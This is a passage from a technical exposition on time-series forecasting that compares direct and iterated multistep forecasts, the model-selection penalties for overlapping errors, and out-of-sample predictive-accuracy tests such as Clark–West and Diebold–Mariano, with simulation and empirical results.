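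Hansen replies that the two results may not conflict. The efficiency theorems assume that the true process has infinitely many lags and that the number of lags in the selected model grows with the sample. In a large sample, AIC then compares a model with many lags to the same model with one more. The coefficient on the extra lag is close to zero, and the ordinary penalty is correct.

The required penalty depends on the persistence of the part of the added predictor that the lags already in the model don't explain. A lag of inflation may be highly persistent, but once the model has enough lags, the unexplained part is nearly uncorrelated from one period to the next, so its overlap factor is close to 1. For a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 and h = 4, adding the first lag to a model with only a constant requires a penalty larger than the usual 2, while adding an unnecessary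 second lag requires only 2.

Unemployment is different because two lags of the change in inflation explain little of its movement, so the unexplained part is almost as persistent as unemployment itself. A forecaster can therefore use ordinary AIC to choose between eight and nine lags of inflation at h = 4, but needs a corrected criterion to decide whether to add unemployment.

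## Choosing one model and iterating it, or choosing anew for each horizon

In the examples where AIC or the F-test switched models between h = 1 and h = 4, the forecaster made direct forecasts and so chose a model again at each horizon. A forecaster who iterates usually chooses one model by its one-period fit and uses it at every horizon. AIC and BIC can still select different models, but neither selection depends on the horizon. The errors of a one-period model don't overlap, so the F-test, AIC and BIC need no correction for overlap.

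Iterating a one-period model makes every forecast depend on that model being right, because iteration compounds any mistake in it. Direct regressions avoid this problem but are noisier.

### Raising a coefficient to a power, or estimating it directly

Suppose a series y(t) has a mean of zero and follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient a = 0.8. The best forecast h periods ahead is a^h times today's value. The forecaster can estimate a from a one-period regression and raise the estimate to the power h, or estimate a^h directly by regressing y(t+h) on y(t).

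The table compares the two methods for 100 observations and an error variance of 1, using large-sample formulas. The last two columns show how much estimation error adds to the MSFE.

| h | True a^h | Standard error, iterated | Standard error, direct | Added to MSFE, iterated | Added to MSFE, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
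| 4 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.042 | 0.068 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.123 |

At h = 12, the iterated estimate has to be small. If the forecaster's estimate of a is 0.74 or 0.86, one standard error from the truth, its twelfth power is 0.03 or 0.16. The direct regression doesn't require the effect of today's value to fade, so it could easily produce a coefficient of 0.3 or −0.1.

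The direct forecast's MSFE is still only about 1 percent higher than the iterated forecast's at h = 4 and 4 percent higher at h = 12, because most of the MSFE comes from future shocks that neither method can predict.

In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2009) made a similar comparison with a coefficient of 0.9 and samples of 50 to 1,000 observations. The advantage of iterating was largest when the horizon was long relative to the sample, and it shrank quickly as the sample grew. They also proved that if the shocks are symmetric, both methods' forecasts are unbiased, even though their coefficient estimates are biased.

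### When the one-period model is wrong

Suppose the series is the sum of a slow-moving component and noise that lasts one period. The series' correlation with its own past is 0.30 at a lag of one period and falls by 5 percent with each further period. The forecaster uses a model with one lag.

Iterating that model to h = 4 gives a coefficient of 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, so the forecast is very close to the mean. The correct coefficient on today's value is 0.26, and a direct regression estimates it without bias in large samples. If the coefficients were known, the direct forecast's MSFE would be 6 percent lower than the iterated forecast's at h = 4 and 3 percent lower at h = 12.

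With 100 observations, estimating the direct coefficient adds about 3 percent to the MSFE at both horizons. The direct forecast is therefore better at h = 4, but the two methods are about equal at h = 12. With 400 observations, the direct forecast is better at both.

Adding lags to the one-period model may work better than switching to direct forecasts. Today's value is a very noisy measure of the slow component, and a weighted average of many past values is a better one. With known coefficients, the MSFE at h = 4 would be 14 percent below the variance of the series for a model with all the past values, but only 7 percent below it for the direct forecast from one lag.

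Comparing the direct and iterated estimates can also reveal a mistake in the one-period model. If that model is correct, the variance of the difference between them is the direct estimate's variance minus the iterated one's. In the first-order example with 100 observations, this gives the difference a standard error of about 0.10 at h = 4. If the iterated coefficient is 0.41 and the direct one is 0.65, the one-period model probably lacks a lag or a predictor.

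To iterate a model with added predictors, the forecaster has to get several equations right. In the roof tile example, building permits belong in the equation for housing starts but not in the one-month equation for sales. A manufacturer that selects predictors for both equations will keep permits and can iterate successfully to h = 2. If it selects predictors only for the sales equation and forecasts starts from their own past, it will drop permits, the one variable that matters at h = 2.

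### A comparison on 170 economic series

Theorists tended to favor direct forecasts because a model with a few lags is unlikely to be exactly right. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested this view in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, using 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. They forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Most of the forecasts started in 1979, and each used only earlier data.

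They either fixed the number of lags at 4 or 12, or used AIC or BIC to choose it from 0 to 12. They applied the criterion to the one-month fit for iterated forecasts, and separately at each horizon for direct forecasts. The table shows the MSFE of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, averaged over all the series, so a number above 1 means that iterating was better.

| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
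|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |

With AIC, iterated and direct forecasts tied at 3 months, and iterated forecasts were better at every longer horizon. With BIC, direct forecasts were slightly better at horizons up to a year. BIC selects fewer lags, so its one-month model more often has too few, and iterating that model compounds the error.

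Iterating with AIC had the lowest average MSFE, or tied for it, at every horizon among the eight combinations of method and lag rule. An iterated forecast was the best of the eight for about 70 percent of the series at 3 months and 81 percent at 24 months.

Marcellino and colleagues selected lags for the direct forecasts with the ordinary AIC and BIC penalties, which are too small when forecast errors overlap. This may have put the direct forecasts at a disadvantage, but it can't be the main reason the iterated forecasts did better, because they still had a 10 percent advantage at 24 months when the number of lags was fixed at 12.

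The results were very different for the 35 series on prices, wages and money. This table shows their average MSFE relative to an iterated forecast with four lags:

| Lags | Iterated, 6 months | Direct, 6 months | Iterated, 12 months | Direct, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Chosen by AIC | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

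A forecaster who iterated a model chosen by BIC could have switched to direct forecasts and reduced the MSFE by about 13 percent. Switching to 12 lags and continuing to iterate would have reduced it slightly more. With 12 lags, it made little difference whether the forecasts were iterated or direct.

The example of a slow component plus noise predicts this result. In the eight wage and price series where direct forecasts had helped most, Marcellino and colleagues found that the effects of past values fade slowly over many lags, as they do in such a mixture. For the other 135 series, direct forecasts gave no average improvement at any horizon, whichever lag rule the researchers used.

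Adding a second variable increased the advantage of iterating. Marcellino and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of series at random and used lags of both to forecast each one. With AIC, the average ratio at 24 months was 1.15, compared with 1.09 for models with one variable. A larger model has more coefficients, so estimating them again for each horizon adds more estimation error.

The averages don't show how widely the results differed between series. In one-variable models chosen by BIC, direct forecasts lowered the MSFE by at least 14 percent for a tenth of the series at 12 months and raised it by at least 20 percent for another tenth at 24 months.

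### Adding predictors in two simulated systems

Pesaran and colleagues (2010) examined the choice of predictors as well as lags. They simulated two systems in which the target depends on its own last value and on factors that the forecaster can't observe directly. The forecaster estimates each factor from 30 noisy indicators, then uses a window of 60, 120 or 240 observations to select a model and forecast up to 24 periods ahead. The predictors explain either 20 or 80 percent of the target's variance one period ahead.

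In one system, both factors affect the target in the next period, so all the predictors are useful at h = 1. Iterated forecasts were better than direct ones at 3, 6, 12 and 24 periods ahead, for every window and with both AIC and BIC.

They also tested their modified AIC on this system, in six multivariate cases at each horizon, from three windows and two levels of predictability. The simpler version, which they call band-diagonal, gave better direct forecasts than ordinary AIC in three of the six cases at h = 6 and five at h = 24. Selecting models with the pooled system of non-overlapping regressions beat ordinary AIC in four cases at h = 6 and all six at h = 24.

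The other system is a chain like the one from permits to sales. The first factor affects the second, the second affects the third, and the third affects the target. The first factor takes three periods to affect the target, so a criterion based on one-period fit provides no basis for selecting it. The iterated forecasts used only the selected variables.

These are the MSFEs for the chain when predictability is high:

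| Window and method | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 | h = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, iterated, AIC | 5.73 | 5.96 | 5.72 | 5.77 |
| 60, direct, AIC | 5.65 | 6.55 | 6.59 | 7.25 |
| 60, direct, band-diagonal AIC | 5.62 | 6.45 | 6.47 | 7.56 |
| 60, direct, BIC | 5.63 | 6.25 | 6.22 | 6.68 |
| 240, iterated, AIC | 5.44 | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 240, direct, AIC | 4.89 | 5.65 | 5.73 | 5.73 |
| 240, direct, band-diagonal AIC | 4.92 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.66 |
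| 240, direct, BIC | 4.92 | 5.61 | 5.62 | 5.64 |

When AIC was used, choosing the model again at h = 3 instead of iterating one model lowered the MSFE by 10 percent with a window of 240 observations, 6 percent with 120 and 1.5 percent with 60. This advantage had disappeared by h = 6. At h = 24 with the shortest window, the direct AIC forecast was 26 percent worse than the iterated one.

When the predictors explained only 20 percent of the variance, the iterated multivariate forecasts were better than the direct ones at all four horizons. The system was designed to favor direct forecasts, yet they were better only at a short horizon and with a strong signal.

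The band-diagonal AIC beat ordinary AIC in four of the six multivariate cases at h = 6, all six at h = 12 and four at h = 24. Both failures at h = 24 came with the 60-observation window, which leaves only 36 pairs of predictors and targets, probably too few to calculate a reliable penalty.

Ordinary BIC beat the band-diagonal AIC in all 18 multivariate cases at h = 6, 12 and 24. BIC's larger penalty probably helped offset the overlap. Little was predictable at those horizons, which also favors any strict rule.

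### The same 170 series with factors added

Pesaran and colleagues then returned to the 170 US series. They extracted one factor from each of five groups of series, such as employment or interest rates, and used AIC or BIC to choose which factors to add to a series' own lags. They estimated each model on a moving window of 10 or 20 years.

The table shows average MSFEs for the 20-year window with AIC, relative to those of an iterated forecast from lags alone with a 10-year window. This benchmark is set to 1.

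| Predictors and method | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lags, iterated | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.994 |
| Lags, direct | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 1.087 |
| Lags and factors, iterated | 0.974 | 1.028 | 1.058 | 1.117 |
| Lags and factors, direct | 0.949 | 0.995 | 1.049 | 1.134 |
| Lags and factors, direct, band-diagonal AIC | 0.947 | 0.993 | 1.035 | 1.103 |

On average, adding factors helped only at 3 months, and only with direct forecasts. But a few very poor forecasts raise these averages. The next table shows the percentage of series for which a model with factors beat the iterated forecast from lags alone, again with AIC and the 20-year window:

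| Method | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated with factors | 66% | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| Direct with factors | 67% | 52% | 44% | 43% |

At 24 months, factors improved iterated forecasts for most series, but improved forecasts from direct regressions for fewer than half. Whether added predictors improve a forecast can therefore depend on the forecasting method as well as the horizon.

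Prices, wages and money were again the exception, and they account for much of the poor average result. For these series, the iterated forecasts with factors had a large bias, meaning they tended to miss in the same direction. At 24 months, their squared bias was 1.24 times the benchmark's entire MSFE, compared with 0.25 times for direct forecasts. Applying a wrongly specified monthly relationship 24 times in a row can produce errors this large.

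With 10 years of data, the extra noise in direct forecasts reduced their accuracy more. At 24 months, direct forecasts with factors chosen by AIC had an average MSFE of 1.252, compared with 1.069 for iterated forecasts. The band-diagonal AIC lowered the direct figure to 1.204, a useful improvement but much smaller than the gain from iterating.

For most individual series, the data can't show which method is better. Among methods that used only lags, Pesaran and colleagues tested the iterated AIC forecast against the others. It was significantly better for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the series at 12 and 24 months, and for fewer at shorter horizons.

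### Other samples and extreme months

The ranking can also depend on the period. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017) extended the comparison to conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one variable given an assumed future path for another, such as the interest rate. Iterating was again usually a little better over a similar period. Direct forecasts did much better in data from the Great Moderation, the calm period that began in the mid-1980s, especially for variables such as prices.

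Marcellino and colleagues and Pesaran and colleagues both used data ending in 2002, before the financial crisis and the pandemic. Marcellino and colleagues also dropped monthly values extremely far from a series' median, a rule that would have removed the collapse in US employment in April 2020.

An extreme month, such as those in 2020, can distort a direct regression more than a one-month model. When the forecaster predicts the change over 12 months, that month is part of the target in 12 overlapping observations, compared with only one in a one-month model. It also appears among the lagged predictors in both. A forecaster with data from 2020 should therefore check whether the selected model changes when the extreme months are left out.

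### Choosing the method and the model together

Selecting the true number of lags, for example with BIC, and then iterating the model doesn't always give the best forecast. The true model for the earlier series, which tends to move in a six-period cycle, has two lags, but the best forecast three periods ahead depends only on x(t). With 100 observations and an error variance of 1, iterating the true model to h = 3 adds about 0.041 to the MSFE. A direct regression on x(t) alone adds about 0.027, because it has only one coefficient to estimate.

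Ing's 2004 paper on multistep predictors makes this point and proposes a criterion that selects the number of lags and the method together for each horizon. The criterion is based on the accumulated squared errors of simulated forecasts. Ing proved that it works for stationary autoregressions with a finite number of lags.

With the same predictors and observations, the direct regression always fits the h-period data in the estimation sample at least as well as the iterated model, because least squares chooses its coefficients to minimize the squared h-period errors. Comparing in-sample fit is therefore not enough to choose between the two methods. The comparison needs a penalty, as it does when choosing between nested models by their SSR.

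In 2005 Frank Schorfheide proposed a criterion for choosing among models that forecast several variables at once. It adds a penalty for estimation noise, which is larger for models with many coefficients, to the squared errors of the h-period forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues describe it as closely related to AIC, but with a different penalty from the one in their own criterion.

Schorfheide and Bhansali also suggested choosing the number of lags in an iterated model by how well the model fits h periods ahead instead of one. The forecaster still estimates each candidate from one-period data, but may select a different number of lags for each horizon, such as two for next month and six for next year.

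## Checking the choice on held-out data at each horizon

With the F-test, AIC and BIC, a forecaster uses the whole sample to judge whether an added predictor will improve forecasts. The forecaster can also forecast part of the past, using only the data available at the time, and see which model did better at each horizon.

### Running the comparison

Suppose there are 100 quarters of data and the forecaster holds out the last 40:

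1. Estimate both models with data up to quarter 60 and forecast h quarters ahead.
2. Move to quarter 61, estimate both models again, and make the next forecast.
3. Continue until the targets run out, recording both models' errors.
4. Average each model's squared errors to get its MSFE, and repeat the exercise for every h.

The estimation window can expand as the forecast date moves forward, or it can keep a fixed length and drop old observations.

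For a direct four-quarter forecast made at quarter 60, the last usable row pairs the predictors from quarter 56 with total inflation over quarters 57 to 60. A program that also includes rows with predictors from quarters 57 to 59 uses inflation from after quarter 60. The number of forecasts also falls from 40 at h = 1 to 37 at h = 4, so comparing horizons again requires common starting dates.

Choosing lags from the full sample can also leak information from the held-out period, which can make a useless predictor look helpful there. Clark and McCracken (2005), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, therefore chose lags with AIC from the initial estimation sample alone.

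### Why the larger model tends to lose

In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a simple test for whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another. For each date, the forecaster calculates

d(t) = e1(t)² − e2(t)²

where e1 and e2 are the errors of the smaller and larger models. The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error, which has to allow for overlap when h is more than one. A value above 1.645 would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

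*A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2023) points out that Diebold and Mariano designed their test for given series of forecast errors. It suits a comparison of two published surveys, for example. But if the models are nested and the added coefficients are zero, both models converge on the same equation as the estimation sample grows, and their errors become identical. The average of d and its standard error then both shrink to zero, and their ratio generally doesn't follow a normal distribution.

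There is also a bias against the larger model. Let f1 and f2 be the two forecasts. Some algebra gives

d(t) = 2 e1(t) × [f2(t) − f1(t)] − [f2(t) − f1(t)]²

If the added predictors are useless, the first term averages about zero, because nothing in the larger model helps to predict the smaller model's errors. The second term is never positive. The larger model therefore tends to forecast worse, by an amount that reflects the noise from estimating coefficients whose true values are zero.

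Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, measured the effect in 48 sets of simulated one-step forecasts. A Diebold–Mariano test at the 10% level should favor a useless predictor 10% of the time, but the median rate was 0.8%. A test this conservative also misses many useful predictors.

When the added predictor is useless, holding out more data makes the test reject even less often. In *A comparison of some out-of-sample tests of predictability*, Pincheira and West (2016) simulated 12-month forecasts modelled on exchange rates. With a useless predictor, the 10 percent test's rejection rate fell from 1.7 percent with 100 forecasts to zero with 740, because more forecasts give a more precise estimate of the average of d, which is negative.

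At long horizons, the test can reject too often instead of too rarely. With 100 initial observations and 40 held out, Clark and McCracken found that the test at the 10% level rejected about 4% of the time at h = 1 and 16.1% at h = 12. Only 29 heavily overlapping forecasts remain at h = 12, too few to estimate the standard error well.

### Clark and West's adjustment

Clark and West remove the bias by adding the squared gap between the forecasts back to d:

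adjusted d(t) = e1(t)² − {e2(t)² − [f1(t) − f2(t)]²}

The forecaster averages this over the held-out period and divides the average by its standard error, which again allows for overlap when h is more than one. The critical values are 1.282 for a 10% test and 1.645 for a 5% test.

Suppose the smaller model forecasts inflation of 2.0 percent, the larger one forecasts 2.6, and inflation turns out to be 2.2. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, so d is −0.12. Adding the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.36, gives an adjusted value of 0.24, which is positive even though the larger model's forecast was worse.

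This happens because the adjusted value equals the first term of the formula above, 2 e1 × (f2 − f1), which is positive whenever the larger model moved the forecast in the right direction, however far it overshot. A significant Clark–West statistic is therefore evidence that the added predictors contain information, but not that the larger model, as estimated, forecasts better.

The same numbers give the weight on the larger model that would have minimized the squared error of an averaged forecast:

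w = (average adjusted d) / (2 × average squared gap between the forecasts)

The larger model has the lower MSFE when w, the best weight on its forecast, is above one half. The Clark–West test checks only whether w is above zero. The same two thresholds apply to the in-sample methods, since the best weight is also one half when the signal strength λ is at its break-even value.

Clark and West applied their test to one-quarter forecasts of US GDP growth for 1985–2004 and one-month forecasts of stock returns for 1964–2004. The added predictors were four lags of an index of economic activity for GDP and the dividend-price ratio for stocks. The last column is calculated from their results:

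| Target and window | MSFE, smaller model | MSFE, larger model | Clark–West t | Best weight on larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, moving | 3.89 | 3.93 | 2.07 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth, expanding | 3.80 | 3.67 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| Stock returns, moving | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stock returns, expanding | 18.91 | 19.14 | 1.17 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the larger model has a slightly higher MSFE (3.93 against 3.89), but the evidence that the index helps to predict GDP is significant at the 5% level. An equal-weighted average of the two forecasts would have had an MSFE of about 3.65, or 6 percent below that of either model, so a forecaster who dropped the index after comparing only the two MSFEs would have missed this improvement.

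Pincheira and West found a more extreme case in Mexican inflation. Their larger model added average inflation across 31 countries to a first-order autoregression. At 24 months its root mean squared error was 1.739, against 1.286 for the smaller model, but the Clark–West statistic was 2.71. A weighted average of the two forecasts, with 20 percent on the larger model, had an error of 1.135. They chose that weight after seeing the results, so a forecaster who had to choose it in advance would probably have gained less.

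The normal critical values are an approximation, which Clark and West based on 400 simulated distributions rather than a proof. The distributions covered different numbers of added predictors and different sample splits. In nearly all of them, a 10% test rejected a true null hypothesis between 5 and 10 percent of the time. In Clark and West's own simulations, the median rejection rate was 8.0 percent. The approximation carries over to longer horizons in large samples if there is only one added predictor. With several, the correct critical value at longer horizons can depend on the data.

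### Two out-of-sample F statistics

Michael McCracken avoided the troublesome standard error by dividing by the larger model's MSFE, much as the ordinary F-test divides by the error variance. With P forecasts, his statistic is

P × (MSFE small − MSFE large) / MSFE large

Clark and McCracken proposed a version based on the direction in which the larger model moves the forecast:

P × average of e1(t)[e1(t) − e2(t)] / MSFE large

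The average in this formula is half the average adjusted d. For GDP growth with an expanding window, the first statistic is 80 × 0.13/3.67, or 2.8, and the second is about 13.

Neither statistic has a normal distribution. For one-step forecasts with equal error variances, the critical values depend only on the number of added predictors, the type of window and the share of the data held out, so researchers can look them up in a table. With one added predictor, an expanding window and half the sample held out, the 5% critical value for McCracken's statistic is about 1.56.

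At longer horizons, overlapping errors make the estimated coefficients, and therefore both statistics, more variable. With one added predictor, the critical value rises in proportion to the overlap factor. For a four-quarter total and a predictor with an autocorrelation of 0.95, that factor is 3.8, so the critical value rises from 1.56 to about 5.9. With 100 quarters of data and half held out, the larger model passes if its MSFE is about 3 percent lower than the smaller model's at h = 1, and about 11 percent lower at h = 4.

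If several added predictors differ in persistence, each has its own overlap factor, so no single multiplier works. Clark and McCracken estimate the factors from the data, then simulate the distribution. They also offer a bootstrap, which many forecasters will find easier. As in the in-sample version, the forecaster builds artificial histories in which the added predictors are useless, but then runs the whole held-out comparison on each history, re-estimating both models at every date. Clark and McCracken used 999 histories and corrected the equations that generate them for small-sample bias.

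The bootstrap matters most for the two t statistics at long horizons. Clark and McCracken simulated inflation with 100 initial observations and 40 held out. Even with large-sample critical values that allow for nesting, the 10% Diebold–Mariano test at h = 12 rejected the null 23.9 percent of the time when the predictor was useless, and the Clark–West version 29.7 percent. With bootstrap critical values, all the tests had rejection rates reasonably close to 10 percent at every horizon.

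The choice of statistic also affects how often the test detects a useful predictor. These are the detection rates for four-quarter GDP growth, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as the predictor, with the same sample sizes and bootstrap critical values:

| Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | 34% |
| Clark–West | 48% |
| McCracken's F | 53% |
| Clark and McCracken's F | 70% |

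### Comparing different stretches of the held-out period

Pitarakis instead solves the problem of identical errors by averaging the two models' squared errors over slightly different stretches of the held-out period. With 100 forecasts, the smaller model's average could cover all 100 and the larger model's only the first 90. The last ten errors then count only in the smaller model's average, so the difference between the averages still varies randomly even if the models are identical.

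Let m1 and m2 be the shares of the held-out period in the two averages, here 1 and 0.9. The test statistic is

√P × (average e1² − average e2²) / (s × √v)

where s² is the long-run variance of the squared errors and v = |m1 − m2| / (m1 × m2). In large samples this follows a normal distribution when the added predictors are useless, without a table or a bootstrap. The result holds for unequal error variances and for very persistent predictors, which the theory behind the other tests excludes. Pitarakis's theory is for one-step forecasts.

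Holding out data reduces the test's power. Suppose the errors are normal with a variance of 1. In the example, s is 1.41 and √v is 0.33, so a 5% test requires the larger model's average squared error to be lower by about 0.078. Ignoring estimation noise, a predictor would need to explain nearly 8 percent of the variance to have an even chance of passing. With another 100 observations for the initial estimates, this corresponds to a λ of about 16, while an ordinary F-test on all 200 observations has an even chance of detecting the predictor at a λ of about 4. The outcome also depends on whether the last ten periods happened to be calm.

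Pitarakis recommends averaging the test statistic over many stretches of forecast errors. For example, the average can cover every stretch containing between 80 and 100 percent of the smaller model's errors, each paired with 90 percent of the larger model's errors. This version is more powerful than the basic test at practical settings, and a correction like Clark and West's raises its power further.

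### What holding data out costs

A forecaster who trusts the F-test might wonder why any of this is necessary. In 2015 Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, sharpened that doubt. (This is Peter Hansen, who did not write the papers on multi-step selection.) They proved that with an expanding window, McCracken's statistic is approximately

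W(full sample) − W(initial sample) + q × overlap factor × ln ρ

Here W, the ordinary Wald statistic for the added coefficients, is about q times F, and ρ is the share of the data in the initial sample. The formula assumes that the added coefficients are small and the added predictors equally persistent. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides of the formula had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.98.

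The re-estimation therefore produces little more than the difference between two familiar statistics. Suppose W is 10 for the full sample, q is 1, h is 1, and half the data are in the initial sample. If W for the first half is 2, McCracken's statistic is 10 − 2 − 0.69, or 7.3, far above the critical value of 1.56. If W for the first half is 8.5, the statistic is only 0.8, which is below the critical value, so the predictor fails the test. The full-sample evidence is the same in both cases, but the statistic is lower in the second because more of the evidence for the predictor comes from the first half.

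When the relationship is stable, subtracting the early evidence only adds noise. The table shows how often a 5% test based on McCracken's statistic would detect one useful predictor at h = 1. These are large-sample calculations from Hansen and Timmermann's formulas.

| Share of data held out | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 75% | 45% | 76% |
| None (ordinary F-test) | 52% | 85% |

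Holding out only the last quarter of the data is common, but it loses much of the test's power. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that holding out 25 percent instead of 75 percent reduces the test's power as much as discarding 42 percent of the sample. But the initial sample can't be too small, because the first forecasts would then come from very poor estimates.

They conclude that a held-out comparison is a poor way to test whether coefficients are zero. The ordinary test has more power and is easy to adapt to unequal variances with a robust standard error.

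### Why forecasters do it anyway

Their argument is about one hypothesis and assumes a stable relationship. If the relationship may have changed, it matters that most of the evidence in the second case above comes from the first half. A predictor that stopped working in 1985 can still have a large full-sample F, and a forecaster deciding what to use next year would want to know that it stopped. The output gap, for example, had a highly significant coefficient over the full sample but did not improve four-quarter-ahead forecasts after 1992. A plot of the running total of d(t) shows when the larger model gained its advantage and whether it has since lost it.

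Held-out data also give some protection against spurious results from a specification search. Hansen and Timmermann agree that data mining is less likely to produce such results in out-of-sample comparisons. A forecaster who tries 20 predictors on the first 60 quarters and picks the best has partly fitted the noise in those quarters, and fitting that noise should not improve forecasts for the next 40.

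The protection disappears if the forecaster looks at the held-out results, changes the model and tries again. It also weakens if the forecaster tries several split dates and reports the most favorable one.

A held-out comparison can also measure how estimation error affects real forecasts. This helps show whether a predictor is worth estimating in a finite sample, which a test of zero coefficients doesn't establish. The relevant figure is the simple difference in MSFE, because the bias that Clark and West remove is part of what the forecaster wants to measure. The difference can still be very noisy when there are only 40 forecasts.

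### Does the larger model need a significant win?

A cautious forecaster might keep the smaller model unless the larger one forecasts significantly better. Costantini and Kunst's working paper *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Institute for Advanced Studies, Vienna, 2018) tests whether this caution improves forecasts.

In their main experiment, the smaller model was a first-order autoregression and the larger one added the previous period's shock. They simulated series of 50 and 100 observations, compared the models' forecasts over the second half of each series, and used the chosen model to forecast the final value. One rule was to choose the model with the lower MSFE. Other rules also required the larger model to pass a test at the 5% level.

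Requiring significance helped mainly when the smaller model was true or nearly true, and mainly with 50 observations. It made forecasts worse over much of the rest of the range. The Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values did particularly badly because it kept the smaller model even when the omitted shock had a sizable effect. Choosing by AIC, with no held-out period, did about as well as the best test-based rule and took far less computing.

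Choosing the model with the lower MSFE over half the sample already resembles using AIC, as Inoue and Kilian's work implies. In this experiment, it was equivalent to a test at a level of around 20%. Adding a 5% test brings back a strict threshold, which more often rejects the larger model even when it would forecast better.

The results were not the same in every experiment. One used artificial data based on British inflation, with the number of lags in both models chosen by AIC. These are the MSFEs:

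| Rule | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simpler model | 0.174 | 0.183 |
| Always the more complex model | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| Lower held-out MSFE | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Lower MSFE and Diebold–Mariano test | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| Lower MSFE and Giacomini–White test | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| AIC | 0.177 | 0.190 |

The null hypothesis of the Giacomini–White test is that the estimated models are equally accurate, which makes the test even stricter. Costantini and Kunst write in their conclusion that the Diebold–Mariano step reduced accuracy in this experiment, but their table shows an improvement. The simpler model was better on average here, so any rule that usually kept it did well.

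In an experiment based on US output growth, the extra test made almost no difference. With 100 observations, the rule with the test gave the better forecast in 123 of 1,000 series and the rule without it in 122. In the other 755, the two rules chose the same forecast.

A forecaster who only wants accurate forecasts therefore has little reason to insist on statistical significance. Claiming that unemployment predicts inflation does require a test, and a full-sample test is usually more powerful than one on held-out data.

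### Less power at longer horizons

Pincheira and West studied how the tests perform when the forecaster iterates a one-period model. The table shows how often a Clark–West test at the 10% level detected useful predictors in two of their simulations, after correcting for differences in false rejections. A rate near 10% means the test detects a useful predictor about as often as it falsely detects a useless one.

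| Months ahead | Exchange rate, very persistent predictor | Commodity prices, less persistent predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 33.4% |
| 6 | 89.0% | 12.7% |
| 12 | 51.2% | 11.0% |
| 24 | 21.8% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 17.8% | 11.2% |

As the horizon lengthens, both models' forecasts approach the mean of the series, so the difference between them shrinks and becomes hard to detect. The forecasts converge more slowly when the predictor is persistent. More data improve detection, but slowly. For the exchange rate at 12 months, raising the number of forecasts from 100 to 740 increased the detection rate from 34 to 71 percent.

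The one nonlinear model, of US inflation, was an exception. The detection rate was only about 25 percent at h = 1 and stayed near that level up to 12 months. The test was also unreliable for this model, with a false rejection rate of up to 21 percent.

Pincheira and West recommend concentrating on short horizons, where the tests are most powerful. That is good advice for finding out whether a predictor contains any information, unless the predictor works with a delay, as building permits do for the roof tile manufacturer.

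The held-out comparison doesn't settle which model to use at 12 months. The lack of a significant difference at that horizon may mean that the predictor no longer helps or that the test couldn't detect its benefit. The forecaster has to rely more on the estimated signal strength and on how quickly the predictor's effect should fade.

### Testing many horizons at once

Pincheira and West compared the models' forecasts of inflation in six countries at five horizons, for a total of 30 comparisons. At the 10% level, the Clark–West test rejected the null hypothesis in 12 of them and the Diebold–Mariano test in five. About three rejections would be expected if the added predictor were useless everywhere, so the 12 Clark–West rejections are probably not all due to chance, but it is hard to tell which ones are.

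The same problem arises for a single country tested at many horizons, as it does in a search over many predictors. If the results were independent, valid 5% tests at 12 horizons would have a 46% chance of at least one false rejection. A stricter level for each test lowers that chance but also reduces power, which is already low at the long horizons.

In 2021 Rogier Quaedvlieg proposed testing all horizons jointly. One of his tests checks whether a forecast is better at every horizon. Its statistic is the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano t statistics, so the result depends on the worst horizon. The other checks whether the forecast is better on average across horizons, using weights the forecaster chooses. Both tests use a bootstrap that resamples blocks of dates and keeps all horizons for each date together, which preserves the correlation between horizons.

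Suppose the t statistics at one to four quarters are 2.5, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.3. The larger model can't pass a test of whether it forecasts better at every horizon, because its smallest statistic is negative, but it might pass a test of whether it forecasts better on average. When a predictor's signal fades at longer horizons, the larger model eventually does slightly worse than the smaller one, so it will usually fail the first test if long horizons are included. The average is more useful to a company that needs forecasts for the whole year, with each horizon weighted by how much an error there would cost.

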